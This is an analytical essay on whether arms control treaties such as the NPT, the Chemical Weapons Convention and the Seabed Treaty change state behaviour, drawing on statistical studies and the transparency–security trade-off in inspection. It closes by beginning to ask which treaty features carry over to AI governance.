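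Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high, but disputed that this made punishment unnecessary. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few mistakes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect one another to violate, so compliance may be high because the rules are easy to follow.

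On this view, the important measure of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut them, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff while the other cut. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country stops complying for a while. In the paper's example, the threat of a two-period suspension can support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. A bigger cut raises the reward for cheating faster than it raises the benefits of the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a longer suspension. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern implies that governments unwilling to punish one another will sign shallow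 treaties and then keep them.

Cold War arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s restricted warships that the great powers badly wanted, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan understated the size of a cruiser by a fifth.

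Downs and colleagues concede that there are exceptions, such as the START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for punishment. They doubt that the treaty changed Soviet behaviour as much as this suggests, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and its past behaviour was no longer a good guide to what it would have done without the treaty. They also admit that their argument "fizzles" if governments seldom face a real temptation to cheat. This may be true of many NPT members, which would want a bomb only if a neighbour had one. For such a country, confidence that its neighbour has no bomb matters more than a threat of punishment.

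So a clean record tells us little about a treaty's effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero.

### Countries inside and outside the NPT

Of the five treaties, only the NPT is suited to statistical analysis, because a fair number of countries stayed outside it for decades, and several members and several non-members tried to build a bomb. Simply comparing members with non-members would still be badly misleading, as an invented example shows.

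A treaty can look effective without changing what states do if the countries that join are mostly those with little interest in the weapon. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year. The other 20 are tempted, and each has a 10 per cent chance. If 78 of the uninterested countries and five of the tempted ones join a treaty, and joining changes nobody's behaviour, the average chance is about 1.5 per cent among members and 8.9 per cent among non-members. A researcher who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

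Researchers can avoid this mistake by matching, which means comparing each member with a non-member that resembles it in every relevant way except membership. In the example, they would compare the five tempted members with the 15 tempted non-members. The chance is 10 per cent in both groups, so they would correctly find no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied this method to the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Earlier statistical work had not settled whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Of 13 studies they listed, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. These counts come from *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, part of Danny Bressler's two-part review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

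Fuhrmann and Lupu studied country-years, meaning one country in one year, from 1970 to 2000. They used a measure of each government's prior willingness to join treaties as an indication of what it had wanted before it decided on the NPT. From this and other characteristics, they estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it and compared the outcomes.

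States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. Members were also less likely to acquire a bomb.

### Can anyone identify the effect?

Matching works only if the researcher can tell which countries were tempted to build a bomb. Bressler objects that governments have good reason to hide this. A country that wants a bomb will try to hide its interest, and a country that doesn't want one may be suspected anyway.

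Bressler distinguishes three kinds of treaty members. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of civilian technology or the fear of becoming outcasts. A third group joined under one government, and a later government regretted it but could hardly expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, and the data do not show which countries belong to them. West Germany, which took six years to ratify, seems to belong to the second. Iran may belong to the third, because it joined under the shah, who was overthrown in the 1979 revolution.

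A proper experiment would assign NPT membership at random, or rerun history without the treaty. Since neither is possible, Bressler suggests that what effect the NPT had may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's term for a question that the available data cannot answer.

The data are also sparse and uncertain. Nuclear programmes are secret, so historians disagree about when some of them began and ended, and few countries ever finished one. Moving a start date or reclassifying one or two countries can change the result. More recent years add little, because by 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, leaving almost no non-members to match with members.

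Fuhrmann and Lupu anticipated the objection about hidden motives. In their 2016 article, they found that an unmeasured factor would need quite a strong influence on both joining the treaty and seeking the bomb to reverse their result. Bressler accepts this and calls their estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but still thinks we cannot be sure that the treaty caused the difference.

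That seems right. A sensitivity test can show how large a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, but not whether one exists, and a government's secret wish for a bomb could easily be a large one. The figures of 6.65 and 1.14 per cent are better evidence than a simple comparison of members with non-members, but nobody should quote them as the measured effect of the treaty.

The estimate could also be too low. Matching compares members with non-members in a world where the treaty exists, and the treaty may restrain countries that never joined. A non-member in 1985 had neighbours that had given up the bomb, and the treaty barred member states from selling it nuclear material without safeguards. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that governments joined the NPT when there were signs that it was working, because these signs reassured them that others would comply. If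 so, some countries lacked interest in the bomb partly because of the treaty, and researchers who treat that lack of interest as independent of the treaty will underestimate the treaty's effect.

If statistics cannot settle the matter, we can look at how the treaty works in particular cases. The other half of the review, Bressler's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (CSIS, March 2021), concludes that the NPT has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. Its best evidence comes from inspections, such as those that exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under NPT safeguards.

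Sceptics reply that countries join because they do not want the bomb, and that a treaty with no enforcement of its own will not restrain a government that feels threatened. The second objection is weaker, because other governments can impose sanctions or threaten force, and inspections help them decide when to do so. Even a treaty that only sorted countries by their intentions would be of some use, since a refusal to join would show other governments which countries to watch.

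The sceptics have a stronger case when they point to other causes, since the superpowers might have restrained their allies without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bressler cites a formal model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the treaty depends largely on the superpowers colluding to do this. But that collusion cannot be the whole explanation, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

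### A gloomier result from 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked whether international treaties in general achieve what governments intend, and found that most don't. By Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, which yielded 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

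The team sorted the treaties into six policy fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security. Some treaties were associated with harm. For example, child labour tended to increase after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

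Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion by a court or committee. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups did better than those negotiated by hundreds of participants. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found more of an effect than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. The team suggests that the attention and contacts during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation.

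In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except on trade and finance. Downs and colleagues had already concluded that enforcement is important, based on theory and a handful of cases. But the paper's title overstates its findings. Poirier and Hoffman write that treaties in the other five fields "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are two very different conclusions. A pooled result that is not statistically significant may only mean that there were few studies or that they disagreed.

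The meta-analysis is even less informative about arms control. The team came from public health, and its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), limited the review to outcomes connected with health or the conditions that affect it. Those conditions include armed conflict, so a study of deaths in war would qualify. It is much less clear that a study of nuclear programmes would, and nobody could do a quantitative study of the absence of missiles on the seabed. The planned search also ended in July 2014, two years before Fuhrmann and Lupu published.

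The child labour result is a warning about selection, which can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them. Someone comparing members with non-members could then wrongly blame the treaty for the members' conduct. Arms treaties more often attract states that would have shown restraint anyway, which makes the treaties look more effective than they are.

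### Each treaty against its likeliest alternative

Apart from the NPT, there are too few cases for statistical analysis of these treaties, because either nearly every country joined or nobody had the weapon. We can still use the plans, budgets and announcements governments made before each treaty to judge what they would probably have done without it.

In the table, "strong" means that a state gave up a weapon it had or was about to get, and that the treaty explains this better than anything else does. "Moderate" means that behaviour probably changed, but other causes could explain much of the change. "Weak" means that governments would probably have done about the same without the treaty.

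| Treaty | Likeliest course without it | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States and Russia scrap old weapons but keep a reserve; other owners keep theirs in secret | Strong for stockpiles, weak for use |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | More countries keep the option of a bomb and some of them build it, with fewer inspections to give warning | Moderate |
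| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | The US Army fields a few weapons, and a Chinese company sells others | Moderate |
| Outer Space Treaty | The superpowers keep the promises they made in 1963 and rely on missiles | Weak for weapons in orbit, moderate for territorial claims |
| Seabed Treaty | Missiles stay on submarines | Weak |

Lamberth and Scharre take a more favorable view in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, counting the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed as successes, in the sense that states accepted these early bans and have kept them. But they also observe that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that "are not especially valuable", the kind states were most likely to forgo without a treaty.

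**Chemical weapons.** Not all of the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents can be credited to the convention. Congress had ordered the old American weapons destroyed in 1985, eight years before the convention was signed. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, but the agreement never came into force. Without the convention, both would probably have kept a few thousand tonnes, and the United States might have kept its new binary shells.

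India is a better test, because no superpower agreement covered it and no army had defeated it. In 1992 India and Pakistan signed a declaration renouncing chemical weapons. When India joined the convention, it declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, which it destroyed under foreign inspection by 2009. India had little apparent reason to reveal those weapons, or to pay to destroy them, except that the convention required it. India's case is the main reason for grading the evidence on stockpiles as strong.

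The evidence that the convention prevents use is much weaker. Syria used gas both before and after it joined. Most other members have not used gas, but most of them had not used it in the decades before 1993 either. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that armies kept the laws of war mainly when the enemy did. Treaties helped the two sides agree on what restraint meant, but one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. The victims in Syria had no gas to retaliate with, so Morrow's finding gives little reason to expect that a treaty alone would have protected them.

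**Blinding lasers.** The timing is the best evidence that the laser ban had an effect. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, its rifle-mounted laser, while negotiators were settling the text, five weeks after the Army had ordered the first batch. Without the campaign and the conference, the Army would presumably have received at least that batch. The protocol was not yet law, so the negotiations must have prompted the cancellation. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties have most of their effect early, though a single case cannot confirm it. It also gives some reason to doubt their advice that a treaty without enforcement is hardly worth negotiating.

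The grade is only moderate because the Pentagon saw little military use for the weapon and might have dropped it after a few years anyway. No blinding is known to have occurred since then, but this adds little evidence that the treaty worked, because other countries may also have seen little use for the weapon.

The superpowers promised in 1963 not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and they kept those promises for more than three years before they signed the Outer Space Treaty. They preferred missiles in silos anyway. The Soviet Union did build a fractional-orbit system, but it began work on it several years before the treaty, so we can't tell from the design whether legal concerns influenced it.

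States also did not always need a treaty to show restraint in space. Lamberth and Scharre point out that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons under a tacit understanding. They conclude that an agreement's legal status matters less than each side's fear that the other will retaliate. If they are right, the 1963 declarations might have been enough to keep bombs out of orbit without a treaty.

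The ban on territorial claims probably did more. Governments have often claimed nearly uninhabitable places, and by the mid-twentieth century seven had claimed parts of Antarctica. Yet the United States landed astronauts on the Moon six times without claiming any of it. When eight equatorial countries claimed the geostationary orbit in 1976, other governments could cite the ban in response. But the UN had rejected territorial claims in space before 1967, so here too an earlier, non-binding promise deserves part of the credit.

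**Weapons on the seabed.** The Seabed Treaty has the best compliance record of the five, but there is the least evidence that it changed what states did. Submarines were a better place for missiles than the seabed anyway, and as far as the public record shows, no government cancelled a seabed programme because of the treaty.

The intelligence reports about Russia could change this assessment and the one for orbital weapons. For the first time in decades, a party may seriously want what these two treaties forbid. If Russia has a nuclear satellite or a seabed missile ready and does not deploy it, that would be better evidence that the treaties restrain states than half a century in which almost no state wanted such weapons. Even then, Russia might have held back because it feared how the United States and China would respond, rather than because of the treaties.

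## Why are such treaties rare, and when do states accept inspection?

Most weapons are not covered by any treaty, and governments usually don't demand inspection. Yet inspection may make treaties work better. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the best evidence of having changed what states did, has permanent inspectors.

Arms control treaties are rare even though weapons are expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, around 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. Two rivals with a hundred tanks each are in much the same position as two rivals with a thousand each, but they spend less, so both should gain from a limit. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. They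 ask why a state that intends to comply would refuse them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control treaties are rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns the base's layout and what else is there, which helps anyone planning to attack it. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state an easier target. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and say it is often so severe that no level of inspection meets both requirements.

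### The model: a deal without inspectors

The model has two states: a suspect, which could build new weapons, and a watcher, which wants to prevent this. In every period they divide something they both want, worth 1 in total. Under a deal, the suspect doesn't arm and the watcher lets it have a larger share. If the watcher catches the suspect cheating, the deal ends, and the watcher may attack or build up its own forces.

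If the suspect admits no inspectors, the watcher has to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- **δ** (delta): how much a payoff in the next period is worth today, as a fraction between 0 and 1
- **λ** (lambda): the chance that one period of secret work gives the suspect its new weapons
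- **τ** (tau): the chance that the watcher detects this work if it has not yet succeeded
- **k**: the cost to the suspect of one period of work
- **S**: the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by keeping the deal
- **W**: what the suspect can expect from a conflict once it has the weapons
- **V**: what the suspect can expect if the deal collapses before it has them

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one period of secret work minus its cost. The left side is the largest penalty the watcher can threaten, which is the loss of a reward. The watcher cannot offer a reward bigger than S, because it would then do better without the deal. The suspect loses the reward if the work succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher notices. Success always ends the reward because the model assumes that new weapons become known at once.

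This example uses invented numbers, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1, W = 9 and V = 3. Everything the two states will ever divide is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today, so the weapons would raise the suspect's prospects from 3 to 9 out of 10. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 3) = 0.44. The penalty is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1, or 0.09 + 0.81τ. For the penalty to reach 0.44, τ must be at least 0.35/0.81, or about 0.43.

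If the watcher's spies would detect the work only one time in five, the penalty is about 0.25. The suspect would cheat, and because the watcher knows this, it offers nothing.

The necessary chance of detection depends heavily on how fast the suspect can work. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.15, that chance rises from 0.43 to about 0.75. A country with a skilled nuclear industry therefore needs closer watching than a beginner. A limit of zero bombs also requires closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret bombs would change the balance of power much more if the limit were zero.

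### How inspection can sink a deal

Inspectors raise τ. But they may also raise the watcher's prospects in a conflict and lower the suspect's, because the watcher now knows where to strike. A deal with inspectors has to pass the test above, with S and V recalculated for such a conflict, and also a test of whether the inspections are safe:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what the watcher could expect from a conflict in which it used the inspectors' knowledge. (The paper writes it as another W with its own labels.) The watcher can attack in the next period, which is worth δX. The suspect can openly expel the inspectors and then start arming, which is worth everything after δX on the left side. V is still 3 in this case because the inspectors have gone. The deal must offer each state at least as much as the alternative described above, and the two states have only 1/(1 − δ)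 to share. The 1 at the start is the current period, which they have already divided.

With the same numbers, the left side is 4.14 + 0.9X and the right side is 10, so X can be at most about 6.5. The watcher's prospects in a conflict are 6 without inspectors, so inspection can improve them by only about half a point before the watcher would rather attack than give the suspect what it needs to stay in the deal.

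The table adds some more invented numbers to compare three levels of inspection.

| Inspection | Chance of detection | Chance needed to deter cheating | Prospects in a conflict (watcher, suspect) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.43 | 6 and 3 | No deal: the suspect would cheat |
| Limited | 0.6 | 0.53 | 6.4 and 2.7 | Deal |
| Almost unlimited | 0.9 | 0.68 | 7 and 2.2 | No deal: the watcher would exploit what it learned |

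The strictest inspections are the best at catching cheating, but they still destroy the deal. By exposing the inspected state, they improve the inspecting state's prospects in war, so it demands more in peace. That leaves less to reward the inspected state with, so the deal also needs a higher chance of detecting cheating.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This result depends on inspections that can be made as good as necessary, and they assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm and cost almost nothing. The measurement errors at large plutonium plants show that some technologies are hard to check even with the owner's full cooperation.

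### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes, though Saddam planned to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm from outside that the weapons were gone, yet Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors who could have cleared it.

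Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors to the risk that inspections would also reveal how Saddam was protected. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. He lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

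This explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is weaker. Saddam's removal had been official American policy since 1998. The inspectors who returned in November 2002 could enter the palaces and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded less than four months after their return.

The period between the world wars is a cleaner test, because the great powers limited some weapons and failed to limit others. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any being built. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments considered such violations marginal.

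Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Governments knew that inspectors could cope with this, because Allied teams had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know, and the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers also worried that if France learned of the shortages, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

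Both superpowers understood the problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries agreed on a rather similar limit without inspectors in the SALT I negotiations. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because only launchers could be counted by satellite.

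*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a later paper that shares an author with the first, puts more weight on the difficulty of telling space rockets from missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space centres by 1962, but both kinds of rocket used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s they were easier to tell apart, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known sites above ground. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, since it had fewer missiles and would have been kept behind. All three explanations may be right, and two rounds of talks are too few to separate their effects.

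The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did include inspectors. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whose mobile launchers were hard to track by satellite. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to stealth technology and radar, and the CIA advised dropping inspections altogether.

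American engineers solved part of the problem with an X-ray scanner. One Soviet factory assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. The scanner, installed at the factory gate, measured the second stage through the closed container, so inspectors could recognise a banned missile while learning little about the permitted one.

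Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about secrecy. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see the poor state of Soviet divisions, "all that shame". The politicians, who had concluded that much military secrecy did more to hide incompetence than to protect the country, overruled him.

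The scanner is good evidence for the theory, because it reduced exposure before the two sides signed. Moscow's change of mind fits the theory less well, because Soviet secrets were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but the leadership considered them less worth keeping. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that such judgements can change, and recommend more research on ways to verify treaties without exposing secrets. But if the trade-off depends on what leaders think of their own secrets, outsiders will find it hard to predict whether a deal is possible.

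Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore affected some very large arms races, though it didn't necessarily cause that spending. Governments may also want weapons for reasons the model leaves out, such as prestige, jobs or concern about a third country, and in those cases they may never discuss inspection.

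### What kinds of technology can states inspect?

Nearly all military technology is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual-use" doesn't by itself explain why states can control some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe instead classify technologies on two scales.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses develop along the same path, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships because they have guns and armour, and converting a cargo ship into a warship takes a lot of work. Enriched uranium, however, looks the same whatever its owner intends. When uses are hard to distinguish, outsiders need closer inspection to detect cheating.

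*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Integration therefore affects how much inspection states can tolerate, while the first scale affects how much a treaty needs.

The placements below come from the article and from Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, except the one for seabed weapons, which they don't rate. That placement is for 1969 and is inferred from the American argument that year that a nuclear launch site would be large and hard to hide.

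| Treaty | Technology | Are civilian and military uses easy to distinguish? | Integration (armed forces, economy) | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Production of nuclear material | No | Low, low | International inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals | No | Low, high | International inspectors, with protection for secrets |
| Outer Space Treaty | Satellites and orbital weapons before 1970 | Yes | Low, low | Each country's own intelligence |
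| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear installations on the sea floor | Yes (inferred) | Low, low (inferred) | Observation by the parties |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Lasers | Yes | High, high | No procedure; countries would have to notice for themselves |

The pattern fits the theory well. Inspectors monitor the two technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, and in both cases the weapons are kept separate from the rest of the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn very little about a country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet citizens working as IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear secrets. They also thought inspection would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

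Chemicals are a harder case because the chemical industry supplies almost every other industry. The convention's protections for trade secrets made inspection tolerable, and many chemical companies were already used to visits from their own governments' inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five cases fall into what they call the "dead zone", where uses are hard to distinguish and integration is high: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. They expect AI to fall there too. The only arms control agreement they found in this group is the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

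Space technology is their best evidence, because it moved from one group to another. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s armed forces and companies both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans insisted was civilian but could not easily prove harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

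However, the scales compare military uses with civilian ones, while a treaty may have to separate one military use from another. Lasers count as easy to distinguish because an army's dazzler doesn't look like a surgeon's laser. But the difficulty with the laser protocol is telling a weapon designed to blind people from a rangefinder or dazzler that happens to do so. A high score on this scale therefore doesn't show that anyone could verify the ban.

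The ratings also require judgement. The article describes chemical and biological weapons in nearly the same terms, as specialised weapons closely related to widespread civilian technologies, but it puts only modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology belonged there too, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a large exception to the theory.

### How common is inspection?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from Uppsala University's database, into four groups by how strong their oversight is. In the strongest group, an independent body verifies compliance. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth group has no oversight at all and is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

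Independent verification was mostly a product of one decade. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with it, the 2000s none and the 2010s two.

The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026, so we should treat it as preliminary. It also counts every agreement equally, whether it covers a border region or the world's nuclear arsenals. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. This is fair for some treaties, but Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that others can do without formal oversight, because outsiders would notice a violation anyway or because states have little temptation to cheat. The interwar naval treaties, for example, had no inspectors but limited the building of large warships for more than a decade.

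Wan and colleagues think verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment passed after the early 1990s. Egel and Vaynman disagree about trust, arguing that states negotiate with adversaries because they expect to benefit, and that the INF talks succeeded amid considerable tension. The trade-off can reconcile these positions. Inspectors can check whether a rival is keeping the treaty, but a state still needs some confidence that the rival won't use what the inspectors learn in an attack. That was much easier to believe in 1992 than it is now.

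### Three failures

Successful treaties can make inspection look easier to agree on than it is. The Baruch Plan, a protocol on biological weapons and the New START treaty failed at different stages.

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. American advisers had argued earlier that year that inspectors alone would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If governments were barred from running such plants, any government-run plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the Baruch Plan was an attempt to make nuclear technology distinguishable by changing who could own it.

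Accepting the American plan would have left the Soviet Union highly exposed. Foreign officials would have worked all over a secretive country that was still recovering from a German invasion. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the system was in place, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

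The trade-off only partly explains the Soviet refusal. Stalin would probably have refused even if inspection had posed no risk, because he had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the plan would have stopped it while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to the convention that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

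American officials said the protocol's inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger the secrets of drug companies and US defence research. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, though supporters of the protocol thought these objections contradicted each other. A workshop can use ordinary equipment to grow dangerous bacteria from a tiny sample and then clean up. Inspectors would therefore need extensive access to detect much, and most of what they saw would be legitimately secret.

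The American position may also have had a less respectable motive, which was to keep biodefence work secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors might have asked whether the convention allowed that. The preference for secrecy was older than the protocol. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States gave up a chance of routine inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

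The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections took place for about nine years, until both sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, but this did not restore inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

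New START's procedures let inspectors check missiles and bombers without learning too much, and those procedures were the same in 2023 as in 2011. When Putin announced the suspension, he pointed out that Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian strategic bomber bases, and claimed that Western experts had helped. He asked how the same countries could now expect to inspect such bases. The argument suited a government that wanted to put pressure on Washington, but Iran later raised the same objection about its bombed nuclear sites. The model predicts this objection, because what an inspector learns about a base is worth much more to a country that might soon help attack it.

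## Which features of these treaties carry over to AI?

Inspectors who visited a Russian bomber base under New START knew what to count, but an AI treaty would first have to define what its inspectors should count. The main candidates are the chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the models' weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Most of these belong to companies with civilian customers, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their dead zone.

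None of the five treaties resembles AI in every respect, so the table compares them one feature at a time.

| Feature of AI | Closest treaty | Most distant treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count chips, but not weights | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |
| Great civilian value | Chemical Weapons Convention | Seabed Treaty |
| Private developers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Seabed Treaty |
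| Easy copying | Chemical Weapons Convention, loosely | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
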